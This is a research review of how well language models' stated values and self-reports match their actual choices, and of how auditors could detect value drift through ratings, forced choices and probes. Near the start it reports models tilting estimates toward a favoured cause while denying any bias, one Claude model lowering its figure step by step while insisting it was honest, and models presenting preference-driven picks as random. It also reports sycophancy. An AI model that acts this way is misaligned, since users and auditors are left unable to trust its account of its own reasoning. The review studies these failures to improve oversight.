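Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured the good cause about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. Betley and colleagues calculate from these figures that the bet tilted about 80% of the first three models' answers and 16% of GPT-5.6's. For example, if the bet tilts 80 answers in 100 towards the good cause, and half of the remaining 20 favour it by chance, 90 answers favour it in total.

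The researchers then had another model check whether the written reasoning behind each estimate admitted the bias, merely mentioned it, left it out or denied it. They couldn't tell which individual estimates the bet had tilted, so they made the assumption most favorable to the models, that the most candid answers were the tilted ones. Even on that assumption, a large share of the Claude models' tilted estimates must have come with a denial. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 needed an estimate below 40 million to help the good cause. It lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, all while insisting that it was being honest. Qwen and Gemini models often said openly that they were aiming to help the good cause.

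The tilt may partly reflect a tendency to please the user, who presumably wants the good cause to benefit. When the bet only determined whether the user or the friend would choose the charity, Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly. The denials are also hard to interpret, because a model might not detect the bet's effect on its estimate, or it might detect the effect and not report it.

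Another test in the study suggests that models can report a preference correctly and still misdescribe its effects. Models rated leisure activities, then were asked to pick randomly between two of them for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. The GPT and Gemini models, and some Claude models, tended to pick the activities they had rated highly, but the models mostly presented their picks as random. An auditor would have learned more by asking what the models preferred than by asking whether their preferences had affected the picks.

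### Coarse reports or separate routes

A model's self-reports may depend on the same internal states as its choices but be too coarse to reflect small changes in those states. Or the model may produce its reports and its choices through largely separate processes, so that either can change without the other.

If self-reports were only coarse, they should eventually change as the shift in priorities gets larger. The experiments on risk training and misalignment fit this pattern, but the steering experiment doesn't, because the reports didn't change however strongly the researchers steered the choices. Coarseness also can't explain why steering with descriptions changed the reports but not the choices, or why the nano model's self-assessment recovered so much further than its behaviour. The earlier finding that reports can lag behind choices in training is easier to explain if separate processes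 produce the two.

The routes that lead to a model's choices and to its self-descriptions can't be completely separate, though. *Tell me about yourself* trained models only on choices, and their self-descriptions still changed. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training can strengthen an initially weak link between choices and reports. The breadth of the change may matter too. The risk training covered many situations that had little in common except risk, so the simplest thing for a model to learn was a general preference for risk. The steering vectors came from a single task and hardly affected another one. If breadth explains the difference, self-reports will tend to reflect changes that affect a model's behaviour everywhere and miss those confined to one kind of situation, even large ones.

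The undisclosed tilts in *Value Leakage* are only weak evidence that a model's values and its self-descriptions come from separate routes. The bet had a large effect, so coarse self-descriptions are a poor explanation for the denials, but a lack of candour would explain them as well as separate routes would. The openness of the Qwen and Gemini models also suggests that the link between values and reports differs between model families.

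These experiments don't show what would happen if an assistant's weights moved from 60 and 40 to 52 and 48 in all its conversations, since that change is broad but small. Kaplan fine-tuned models on known doses of harmful examples, but measured the drift through behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues varied the strength of their steering, but even their weakest steering with a model's own choices clearly changed behaviour, and they changed appetite for risk, not how much of one value a model would trade for another. No published study appears to shift a model's own value weights by several small, known amounts and measure its self-report each time.

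Researchers could test whether a model's self-descriptions are merely coarse or are produced separately from the priorities that guide its choices. They could train copies of an assistant to give honesty 60%, 58%, 56%, 54% and 52% of the weight, confirm the differences from the copies' choices, and ask each copy to describe its priorities. If the descriptions are coarse, they should stay the same over the smallest steps and change once the difference is large enough. If they are produced separately, they should bear little relation to the copies' actual priorities, however large the difference.

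## Do ratings and stated numbers register more than words?

If a model's self-descriptions are merely coarse, an auditor should be able to get more precise ones by asking for numbers. An assistant that says "honesty matters more to me than comfort" both before and after its priorities drift might put honesty's share at 60% before and 52% after. But if the model produces its descriptions separately from its choices, its numbers will reflect those choices no better than its words do.

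The numerical weights that models reported for condos and refrigerators were somewhat accurate, but their typical errors were larger than this drift in value priorities. Researchers have also tested ratings, exchange rates and probabilities.

### Value questionnaires

The PVQ-40, the standard questionnaire for Schwartz's ten values, asks respondents to rate how much they are like the people in 40 short descriptions, on a six-point scale. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave the questionnaire to eight open models and compared their ratings with what they were likely to write.

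For the comparison, Song and colleagues used 104 real requests and dilemmas, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how close each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing a value if people who held that value more strongly tended to rate the reply as closer to their own thinking. The researchers calculated the probability of each model writing each reply, then ranked the ten values by the average log-probability of the replies that expressed them.

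Rankings from the questionnaire correlated with rankings from the replies at only 0.31 on average. A shorter version of the questionnaire did about as badly, at 0.28, although the two questionnaires agreed fairly well with each other, at 0.74. The ratings therefore predicted other ratings much better than they predicted replies.

The way replies were measured may partly explain this result. Replies that expressed the same value were no more alike in probability than replies grouped at random, so their average may not reflect a stable priority. The method also penalises long replies, and correcting for length changed the correlations to -0.04 and -0.16. The ratings may reflect something real about the models that this measure does not capture.

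In something close to a drift test, the same researchers also compared four models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a text predictor to act as an assistant. Ratings of socially approved values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the probability of replies expressing those values rose in only seven and fell in five. Across all ten values, the changes in ratings were unrelated to the changes in replies, with an average similarity of -0.10 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The changes in replies were similar from one model to another (0.78), so they weren't just noise.

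One reason may be that questionnaire items reveal what they measure. Models could usually identify the value a PVQ-40 item was about, but almost never the value a reply expressed. Instruction tuning made the ratings depend more on the value behind each item, and this effect disappeared when rewording the items made the values less obvious. An auditor who compares ratings before and after an update may partly be measuring how readily the model recognises an item about kindness and gives the approved answer.

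Ratings and choices agree only weakly in both models and people. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared PVQ-40 ratings with choices in dilemmas from Reddit. The correlation was 0.32 for ten models and 0.41 for 47 people.

They also found that prompt wording affected ratings more than choices. Across five versions of the prompt, the models' ratings had a standard deviation of 9.3% of their average, compared with 2.5% for choices. If a stated share of 60% varied that much, its standard deviation would be 5.6 points, and answers to two wordings would typically differ by about 8 points, as much as the assistant's whole drift. Auditors can avoid this by always using the same wording.

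### Asking about one behaviour

General questionnaires may predict behaviour badly because they are general. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, June 2026) compared a standard personality questionnaire with questions about one specific behaviour. For example, a model would rate its intention to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it is "someone who is cautious".

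The researchers tested 11 models under about 54 conditions each, varying the sampling settings, the instructions and the approach to the task described in the questions. They checked whether a model's ratings and behaviour varied together across these conditions. This is closer to what an auditor needs than a comparison between models, because drift is a change within one model.

The personality questionnaire predicted almost nothing, with correlations of at most 0.07 on the three behaviours in the table. The specific questions predicted behaviour much better when the model answered them in the same conversation as the behavioural test. "Honesty" here means handling confidence in answers reliably, not telling users unwelcome truths.

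| | Honesty | Sycophancy | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and behaviour, same conversation | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Ratings and behaviour, separate conversations | 0.53 | -0.07 | 0.12 |
| Ratings in one setting and ratings in the other | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Behaviour in one setting and behaviour in the other | 0.45 | -0.02 | 0.41 |

For sycophancy, the models' ratings stopped matching their behaviour when the ratings and the test were in separate conversations. The ratings stayed fairly similar, but the models behaved differently from how they had straight after the questions. Asking a model to evaluate an approach had apparently led it to adopt that approach. An auditor who asked about sycophancy and immediately tested for it would therefore see a match that the questions had helped to create.

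Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Specific questions are therefore worth using, but only with models whose answers have shown such a correlation.

For the fourth behaviour, implicit bias, the correlation was stable but in the wrong direction. Models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped responses, with correlations of -0.59 in the same conversation and -0.66 in separate ones. The researchers had expected this from similar findings in people. An auditor who knew about the reversal could still learn something from the ratings, but taking them at face value would lead to the opposite conclusion.

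### Answers at the top of the scale

A rating can't register a change that happens beyond the end of its scale. Suppose the assistant rates each value by multiplying its weight by 20, rounding, and capping the result at 10. Honesty comes to 12 before the drift and 10.4 after it, so the assistant answers 10 both times. Comfort rises from 8 to 9.6, which rounds to 10. An auditor would see no change unless they also asked about comfort, whose rating rises by two points.

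Survey researchers can partly correct for answers at the top of a scale with a Tobit model, which *The As-If Machine* (2026) applies to people's attitudes. Someone who picks 5 out of 5 may hold exactly that view or a stronger one, so the Tobit model treats the answer as "at least 5" and uses the lower answers to help estimate the underlying change. In that experiment, about 27% of participants gave the top answer to the most affected question, and the correction made no difference. But if a language model answers 10 every time, there are no lower answers to estimate from.

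*Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of models' ratings of their own work, calls the share of answers at the end of the scale "ceiling compression". Effort ratings showed little of this compression and remained informative even when they varied only slightly. An auditor might similarly learn more by asking how readily the assistant softens bad news than by asking how much it values honesty, because the approved answer to the honesty question is obvious.

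Finer scales don't necessarily make ratings more informative. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer test questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. The ratings carried between 0.95 and 1.88 bits of information out of a possible 6.7, about as much as one or two yes-or-no answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68% of cases, and was right in only 79% of those.

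A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better for every model. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 didn't spread out the models' answers, which stayed near the top. The study is about confidence, and models may use numbers differently when they describe values. If they don't, favourite numbers will be a bigger problem than rounding. An assistant that rounded to the nearest five would report a fall from 60 to 50, which slightly exaggerates the drift, but one that said 60 for anything between 50 and 70 would report no change.

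Cronbach's alpha, a common check on questionnaires, can miss this problem because it measures how consistently people answer questions about the same thing. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), models simulating survey respondents typically gave answers with about half the spread of real people's, yet their alpha was higher than people's in 79% of comparisons. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), simulated respondents almost never used the lowest answer, yet their alpha stayed near 0.94, about the same as people's. An auditor should therefore check the spread of answers as well as their consistency.

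### When the question disturbs the answer

Asking for a rating can also change the thing the auditor wants to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied this with four affective states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They recorded 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight open models ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers built a probe from the model's internal activity to measure a state without asking about it. For wellbeing, they told the model to answer neutral questions as if it were happy and then as if it were sad, and compared its activity in the two cases. The model's later scores showed how far its activity had moved in the happy direction. When the researchers pushed the activity in that direction, another model usually judged the replies to be happier, which suggests that the probe measured something real.

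After each turn, they asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9, then removed the question before continuing the conversation. They compared each rating with two probe scores, one from the reply before the question and one from just as the model began to answer. The earlier score had a significant positive relationship with the rating in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state, and the later score did in 19. Among those combinations, the earlier score explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings and the later one 13.6%.

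The question about the model's state changed the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations across models and states, compared with an ordinary next message. A question about the length of the previous reply changed it by the same amount, so the change didn't depend on asking about feelings. However, the later score has an unfair advantage because the model was producing its rating at that moment, so the probe may have detected the rating as well as the state.

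The ratings also weren't very specific. A rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the probes for the other three states in only 9 of the 32 combinations. Larger models did no better on this test. Over a conversation, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average while the matching probe scores fell.

These are affective states, which can change from one message to the next, so the results don't apply directly to values. A question about honesty can't change a model's parameters, and it should affect a priority that holds across thousands of conversations less than it would a mood. But it might still change how the model weighs honesty in the rest of that conversation, as the questions about sycophancy seem to have changed behaviour. Auditors should therefore measure a model's choices in conversations where nobody has asked about its values.

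The test of specificity applies more directly to ratings. A model's rating of honesty should fall when honesty loses weight and stay the same when only privacy does. If a model's ratings of all its values rise and fall together, they probably reflect something more general, such as how favourably it describes itself.

### Stated exchange rates

A stated exchange rate is less vague than a rating, and an auditor can use it to check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), from Cornell University and the Georgia Institute of Technology, ran this kind of check with prices. They gave six models a person's description of their own preferences and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

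Suppose room A costs $150 and room B costs $200, and the model gives $180 for A and $260 for B as the most the user would pay. A is then $30 below the user's maximum and B is $60 below, so B is the better offer by $30. If the model is asked directly how much B's price would have to change to make the two offers equally good, the consistent answer is a $30 increase. An answer of $10 would differ from that by $20, or about 11% of the rooms' average price.

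The other check uses a third room, C. If the model rates C as a better offer than A by $12, and B as better than C by $18, it should rate B as better than A by $30 when it compares the two directly.

The researchers asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers to separate lasting disagreements from random variation. Direct comparisons reliably disagreed with the separate valuations in 42% of cases for the most consistent model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and in 88% for the least consistent, Llama 3.3 70B. The two methods reliably favoured opposite offers in 2% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. The check with intermediate offers failed in 6% to 69% of cases, usually by smaller amounts.

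The team also looked for the single set of dollar values that best fit all of a model's answers. For flights and apartments, the typical remaining error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price. For hotels it was between 19% and 45%, or $104 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and $247 for Qwen. The domains used different sets of questions, so this doesn't show that hotels are harder for models.

The models were judging on a user's behalf, so these errors aren't evidence about how well models know their own values. The checks also assume that a dollar is always worth the same, which may not be true for someone on a tight budget. But the results show that current models can give precise numbers that are inconsistent with each other.

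An auditor could run a similar check on values by multiplying ratios. Suppose that, after the drift, an assistant's answers put honesty at 1.08 times the value of comfort, and comfort still at twice the value of privacy. Its answers should then put honesty at about 2.2 times the value of privacy. If it still answers "three times", as it would have before the drift, at least one of the three answers is wrong. The check can't identify which one, and an assistant whose answers were all equally out of date would pass.

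Lasting inconsistencies do less harm if the auditor asks exactly the same question each time. If one audit asks for separate valuations and the next for a direct comparison, the resulting difference in answers could look like drift.

### Naming an amount and making a choice

People's answers can also imply different exchange rates depending on the type of question. In a matching task, a person names the amount that would make two options equally good, while in a choice task they pick one. In 1988, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic reported that people gave the more important attribute more weight when they chose than when they matched. When offered two road-safety programmes, most people chose the more expensive one, which saved more lives. But when others named the cost at which the programmes would be equally good, most of their answers implied that the extra lives weren't worth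 the extra money.

If models behave the same way, the assistant's choices will favour honesty more than its stated exchange rate does. Suppose that before any drift its choices imply a rate of 1.5, but it names 1.3 when asked. An auditor who measured its choices in spring and asked for a number in autumn would see a fall of 0.2 even if nothing had changed. That is about half the size of the real drift in the example.

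Some of these gaps may come from noise. Someone who slightly prefers a safe bet to a risky one might pick the safe bet 80% of the time. If naming amounts is harder than choosing, the amounts she names might favour the safe bet only 60% of the time, even though her preference is the same.

O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 323 earlier experiments on risk in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. Most of those experiments had found people more cautious in their choices than in their valuations. Even under the paper's strictest assumptions, only 20% of the experiments were reliably inconsistent with stable preferences.

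They then used newer data that included both kinds of answer from the same people. With stronger assumptions about the noise, they rejected the hypothesis that preferences were stable in about 80% of 84 groups of data. Choices were more cautious in about half of the groups and valuations were more cautious in the other half, so an auditor can't convert stated rates into choice-based ones by adding a standard correction.

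### Stated probabilities

An auditor could describe a case and ask, "How likely are you to tell this user the truth?" instead of asking about weights. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2026) compared such stated probabilities with actual choices. They had GPT-4o choose Pampers diapers, Huggies diapers, or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents per diaper, while Pampers varied from 25 to 40 cents.

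The model made 1,000 choices at each price. It nearly always chose Pampers when they cost less than Huggies, about half the time when they cost 34 cents, and generally less often as the price rose. When the researchers instead asked for the percentage chance that it would choose Pampers, its answers were between 42% and 49% at every price.

The stated probabilities therefore did not reflect even a change from near certainty to an even chance. In the honesty example, when honesty at stake is 6 and distress is 8, the assistant would tell the truth before the drift and stay silent after it. A model that states probabilities the way GPT-4o does might put its chance of telling the truth at 45% both times.

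The model's next-word probabilities did contain the missing information. Just before it named a brand, they closely matched how often it chose each one. But this result comes from one older model and one product, and even the model's choices depended on the question's format. Requiring a one-word answer made them change more abruptly with price.

Stated probabilities can also make a model look more varied than it is. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), asking for one travel destination 300 times produced only two different answers, but asking once for probabilities produced a list of 35 destinations. The researchers count the longer list as an advantage, and it may well be one for simulating a population of travellers. But the two answers are a better guide for an auditor who wants to know what the model will do.

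### Precise, repeatable or accurate

A number is precise if it distinguishes many levels, repeatable if the model gives it again under the same conditions, and accurate if it matches the priority behind the model's choices. A number can have one of these properties without the others. For example, "45.37%" is precise even if the model made it up, and a model that always rates honesty 10 out of 10 gives a repeatable rating even if that rating is inaccurate.

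Even a questionnaire written for language models can be repeatable without being accurate. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), answers fell into five stable and reliable dimensions, but scores on four of them predicted neither how people perceived a model's behaviour nor objective measures of that behaviour. The fifth, verbosity, was a partial exception. The study covered only 25 models, many of them related, so it could have missed weak relationships. Still, the result makes it harder to blame the gap between self-report and behaviour on questionnaires designed for people.

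An auditor can detect drift from inaccurate reports if the error is constant, because it cancels out when the auditor compares two reports. Other errors can make the drift look smaller or hide it. The table compares four assistants whose real share for honesty falls from 60% to 52%. Each gives the same answer every time until its priorities change.

| Error in the stated share | Before drift | After drift | Change the auditor sees |
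|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 points too high | 72 | 64 | -8 |
| Always half as far from 50 as the real share | 55 | 51 | -4 |
| Stuck at 72 | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| 12 points too high before, 20 after | 72 | 72 | 0 |

The second assistant understates the drift, though an auditor could still detect it if the answers varied by less than a point or two. The last two would look identical to the auditor, and repeating the question wouldn't reveal the problem because each would give the same answer every time.

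A biased number can show a shift if it moves with the priority and the update leaves the bias roughly unchanged. Keeping the wording, scale and format the same removes some reasons the bias might change, and avoiding the ends of the scale leaves the number room to move. The auditor still has to check against the model's choices that the number does move with the priority. To do this, the auditor could train a copy of the model so that its priorities shift by a known amount and see how far the stated number follows, although a later update could still change how the model reports.

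## What do forced choices recover, and what do they miss?

An assistant that rates its values from 0 to 10 can give both honesty and comfort a 10 before and after its priorities drift. In a forced choice, an auditor asks which of two statements describes the assistant better, so it can't endorse both.

Psychologists use forced choices because people's ratings have similar problems. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, describe respondents who agree with whatever they read, others who avoid the ends of every scale, and managers who rate everything about a favoured employee highly. In research by Bartram that they cite, managers' judgements of employees' behaviour correlated up to 50% more strongly with related personal attributes when the managers had to choose between descriptions.

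### Counting wins

The simplest way to score forced choices is to count how often each value wins. Suppose an auditor compares honesty, comfort and privacy in pairs, with ten questions for each pair. Between two audits, comfort becomes more important to the assistant and nothing else changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty against comfort | 7 to 3 | 5 to 5 |
| Honesty against privacy | 8 to 2 | 8 to 2 |
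| Comfort against privacy | 6 to 4 | 8 to 2 |
| Total for honesty | 15 | 13 |
| Total for comfort | 9 | 13 |
| Total for privacy | 6 | 4 |

Honesty and privacy each lose two points, although neither has become less important to the assistant. The three totals always add up to 30, so when one rises, at least one other must fall.

Psychologists call scores "ipsative" when they add up to a fixed total. Such scores can rank values within one respondent, but they can't show whether one respondent cares more about honesty than another does. Someone who cares deeply about all three values could have the same scores as someone who hardly cares about any of them.

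A fixed total also distorts correlations. If the scores for k values all have the same variance, the average correlation between them must be −1/(k − 1). For three values this is −0.5, even if people who care about honesty generally care about privacy too. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares found a similar distortion when they scored a questionnaire about 16 traits by counting the choices of 219 call centre operators. Flexible and persuasive operators appeared to earn lower bonuses. Because everyone had the same total score, the total couldn't rise or fall with the bonus, so negative relationships had to offset the positive ones. With a better scoring method, every statistically significant relationship was positive.

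### Estimating strengths from choices

The better method builds on a theory that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Each option has some worth to the respondent, who picks the option with more. If an option's worth varies a little from one question to the next, following a normal distribution, the chance of picking A over B is

Φ((average worth of A − average worth of B) / s),

where s is the standard deviation of the difference. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a gap of zero into a 50% chance and a gap of one standard deviation into 84%.

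Suppose s is 1, and honesty is worth 0.8 to the assistant, comfort 0.3 and privacy 0. Honesty should beat comfort 69% of the time and privacy 79% of the time, and comfort should beat privacy 62% of the time. These rates are close to the 7, 8 and 6 wins in the table. If comfort rises to 0.8, the rates become 50%, 79% and 79%, close to the results after the drift. An auditor who works backwards from the wins will find that comfort has gained about 0.5 on both other values, and that the gap between honesty and privacy hasn't changed.

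The choices still can't show whether comfort rose or the other two fell together, because adding the same amount to all three values leaves every gap as it was. Thurstonian item response models, which Brown and Maydeu-Olivares advocate for scoring questionnaires, can sometimes distinguish these cases. They estimate how strongly each statement reflects its value, and in which direction. For example, "I tell people hard truths" reflects honesty, and "I don't mind upsetting people" reflects a lack of concern for comfort. Someone who cares about both values will tend to pick the first statement, while someone who cares about neither will be more likely to pick the second. The choice therefore gives some information about the overall level of the two values, whereas a choice between two positive statements gives little.

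Brown and Maydeu-Olivares scored 610 people's forced choices by simple counting and with a Thurstonian model. With simple counting, everyone's average score across the 16 traits was nearly the same, between −0.13 and 0.12 standard deviations. With the Thurstonian model, the averages ranged from −1.22 to 1.03, much closer to the range from ordinary ratings.

The pairs that best reveal the overall level are also easy to fake, since a statement like "I don't mind upsetting people" sounds bad. Bürkner (2022), in *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments*, calls this a paradox. A pair resists faking only if both statements sound equally good, but such pairs usually reveal little about the overall level. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, simulated questionnaires in which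 both statements in every pair pointed in the same direction. Even with 30 traits and the best conditions they tried, the correlation between people's true and estimated average scores was no higher than 0.85.

This is a serious problem for an employer comparing applicants, but a less serious one for an auditor looking for value drift, because doubling every weight would leave the exchange rates between values unchanged.

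### Trying to look good

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested whether language models are less able to fake their answers when choosing between two equally desirable statements. The study measured the Big Five personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness), not values. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played 50 invented people whose traits the researchers had set in advance.

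To build the questionnaire, the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of about a hundred statements from 1 to 9. They then chose 30 pairs of statements that concerned different traits but were rated about equally desirable. "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", for example, both scored 9. The largest gap within any pair was 0.18 points.

The models compared statements in pairs on a seven-point scale, from the left one being much more accurate to the right one being much more accurate. The scale has a midpoint, so the choice wasn't strictly forced. Bürkner shows that graded comparisons like these provide more information than simply picking one statement. The grades measure how strongly a respondent prefers one statement, not how much of a value is at stake. For comparison, the models also rated the same 60 statements one at a time.

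Each model answered both questionnaires twice for every character, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. Nine models and five traits gave 45 results for each questionnaire. Telling the models to make a good impression shifted all 45 results significantly on the rating scales, but only four in the matched pairs.

The matched pairs recovered the characters' true traits somewhat less accurately, although the correlation between true and estimated scores was still at least 0.5 for most models. Some of the loss may come from having fewer answers, because 60 statements produce 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

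The drop from 45 shifts to four also partly reflects what the format can't measure. A character who wants to impress will try to look better on all five traits, and a choice between two desirable traits can't register an equal rise in both. The questionnaire has 12 pairs that set a high score on one trait against a low score on another, and all 12 involve neuroticism. If neuroticism is replaced with emotional stability, both statements in every pair are scored in the same direction. Missing a general rise in self-praise is mostly an advantage for an auditor who wants to know a model's relative priorities.

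A comparison of honesty and comfort would be harder to protect in this way. An auditor could write statements that sound equally good in a person, such as "I tell people hard truths" and "I help upset people feel calmer". But an assistant trained to put honesty first may still have learned which answer its developers would approve of.

### When the answer is "it depends"

A forced choice produces an answer even when a model has no settled preference. *Mind the Gap* tested how much this matters with 24 models, using the 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas from the earlier comparison of stated and revealed rankings. The models compared pairs of values in the abstract and also chose between actions in the dilemmas. In some versions they had to pick a side, and in others they could answer "equal preference" or "depends". The rankings excluded these neutral answers.

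When the models could stay neutral in the abstract comparisons, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so if a model stayed neutral on 90% of them, its ranking would be based on only 12 pairs.

When every answer was forced, the correlation between models' abstract value rankings and the rankings from their choices in dilemmas varied widely between models. The correlation generally rose when models could stay neutral in the abstract but still had to choose in the dilemmas, from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Apparently, many of the forced answers had meant little, and the answers models still gave when they could stay neutral reflected preferences that also affected their choices in the dilemmas. More capable models tended to have higher correlations when neutral answers were allowed, but not when every answer was forced.

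When models could stay neutral in the dilemmas as well, the correlation between their stated and revealed values fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some versions of Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model were neutral in nearly every dilemma, so there were too few decisions to rank the values. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that the two differ. An auditor would do better to allow neutral answers to abstract questions and require a decision in concrete cases.

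"It depends" can be the most accurate answer, though it can also be an evasion. If an auditor asks the assistant in the honesty example which value matters more without giving any amounts, "it depends on how much of each is at stake" describes the assistant's decision rule better than "honesty" does.

Models' priorities can also depend on who is affected. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* includes separate rankings for values concerning humans and those concerning other AI systems. On average across ten models, privacy ranked 5.9 places higher when it concerned humans, and truthfulness ranked 3.8 places higher when it concerned AI systems. A model with these priorities could reasonably decline to say whether privacy or truthfulness matters more in general.

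"It depends" is harder to justify when a dilemma already describes the situation, although the description may leave out something important. In forced choices, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each produced fairly similar rankings across five common types of situation. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, GPT-4o scored 0.69 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.76. Models like these have tendencies they could report, so if they answered "depends" to most dilemmas, evasion would be a plausible explanation.

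An auditor can check a neutral answer by asking the assistant what its choice depends on and then varying that condition. For example, if the assistant says it softens the truth for bereaved users, it should choose differently for them than for other users. If it can't name a condition, or its choices don't change with the one it names, the auditor learns little about its priorities from the answer.

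Neutral answers may also help an auditor notice drift. As honesty loses weight, an assistant that used to answer "honesty" might begin to answer "equal". But the assistant could have become more willing to stay neutral without any change in its value priorities, so the auditor would need to follow up with other questions.

### From choices to conduct

A value ranking from forced choices may not hold in ordinary conversations, where nobody gives the model a list of options. Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, compared the two settings with a system called ConflictScope. It generates situations in which two values conflict, has a language model write a user's message for each one, and ranks the values according to the tested model's replies. In open-ended replies, models gave less support to protective values, such as harmlessness, and more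 to personal values, such as the user's autonomy, than they did in multiple-choice questions.

A multiple-choice audit could therefore make a model seem more protective than it is in conversation, and it would miss any drift that affected only conversations.

Other comparisons of forced and open formats disagree, according to a review in *GYROval* (2026). Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' choices looked almost random after correcting for the order and labels of the options. Moore and colleagues found that models were relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

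Giving a model a ranking of values to follow has had mixed results. Liu and colleagues found that including a detailed ranking in a model's instructions improved its match with that ranking by 14%. *Mind the Gap* gave each model its own stated ranking before the dilemmas, which rarely brought its choices closer to the ranking and made the match worse for the Claude models. If those rankings had accurately described how the models made decisions, reminding the models of them should have done little harm.

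Making a model act on its choice is another way to get closer to its real conduct. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of tasks to 20 models from ten developers and told them to pick one task from each pair and do it. In one experiment, the tasks were questions to answer, many of them from the website Quora.

The result closest to the honesty example comes from questions that the models labelled by how likely the person asking was to find an honest answer unwelcome. All 20 models tended to avoid questions they had labelled "high", which Wang and colleagues call "covert sycophancy". Across the models, the effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, so a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time (1 / (1 + 10^(310/400)) = 0.14).

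However, this preference is about which question to answer, not what to say. A model that would rather not assess a weak business plan may still assess it honestly when it has no other option, as in most conversations. The models weren't just avoiding upset users, because they preferred questions with a distressed tone. They agreed only moderately on how to label the questions, and the result could be due to something else the uncomfortable questions have in common.

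Some evidence suggests that the models' choices matched what they do when they aren't given options. When the researchers let them write about anything, 84% of their essays were contemplative. The researchers then created questions that would lead to similar writing, and nearly every model preferred these to real users' questions. This preference may be partly because language models helped create the new questions and the tested models liked well-written ones.

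The order of the options mattered too. In the experiment with questions, six of the 20 models were so biased toward one position that they would pick it at least 76% of the time if they had no other preference. Auditors can reduce this bias by asking every question in both orders. More capable models were less likely to choose in cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No ranking can represent a cycle, so forced choices may be easier to interpret in more capable models.

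Tim, a researcher who posts on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, tested whether value rankings can predict a model's behaviour. The data came from Zhang and colleagues, who had asked models 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other. An automated grader had scored how strongly each reply expressed the two values. Tim treated each question as a contest between the two values and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which is similar to Thurstone's but measures gaps in log-odds.

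The rankings predicted the winners of contests that Tim had left out of the fitting, but much better for some models than for others. They were right 88% of the time for Grok-4 and 86% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 64% for GPT-4o and 62% for o4-mini. Guessing would have been right half the time.

Tim then used Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic, to test 20 pairs of values in longer conversations. The test included only four models, whose rankings had all predicted well, and favoured pairs with large gaps between the two values. The higher-ranked value came out ahead more often than expected by chance. The results were weaker for GPT-4.1-mini, probably because its gaps were smaller. It ranked "dramatic craft" above "narrative restraint" by 1.73, compared with 7.10 for Grok-4.

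Even a gap of 1.73 is large compared with the drift in the honesty example, where the assistant's fall from telling the truth in 67% of cases to 54% is only 0.54 in log-odds. Tim also checked whether the rankings predicted how two models would differ, which is closer to comparing an old version of a model with a new one. The rankings predicted the differences for some pairs but not for others.

The rankings predicted refusals poorly. Tim reworded borderline requests to appeal to each model's highest-ranked values, but this generally didn't make the models more willing to help. The models may follow firmer rules about refusals that override their usual trade-offs. The method also assumes that a value has the same strength in every context, so a drift that appeared only with bereaved users would mostly be averaged out.

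### A direction without a size

A single choice between two named values shows which one an assistant prefers, but not how much of one it would give up for the other. Even an assistant that reports its values accurately would therefore pick honesty over comfort both before and after a small shift in how it weighs them.

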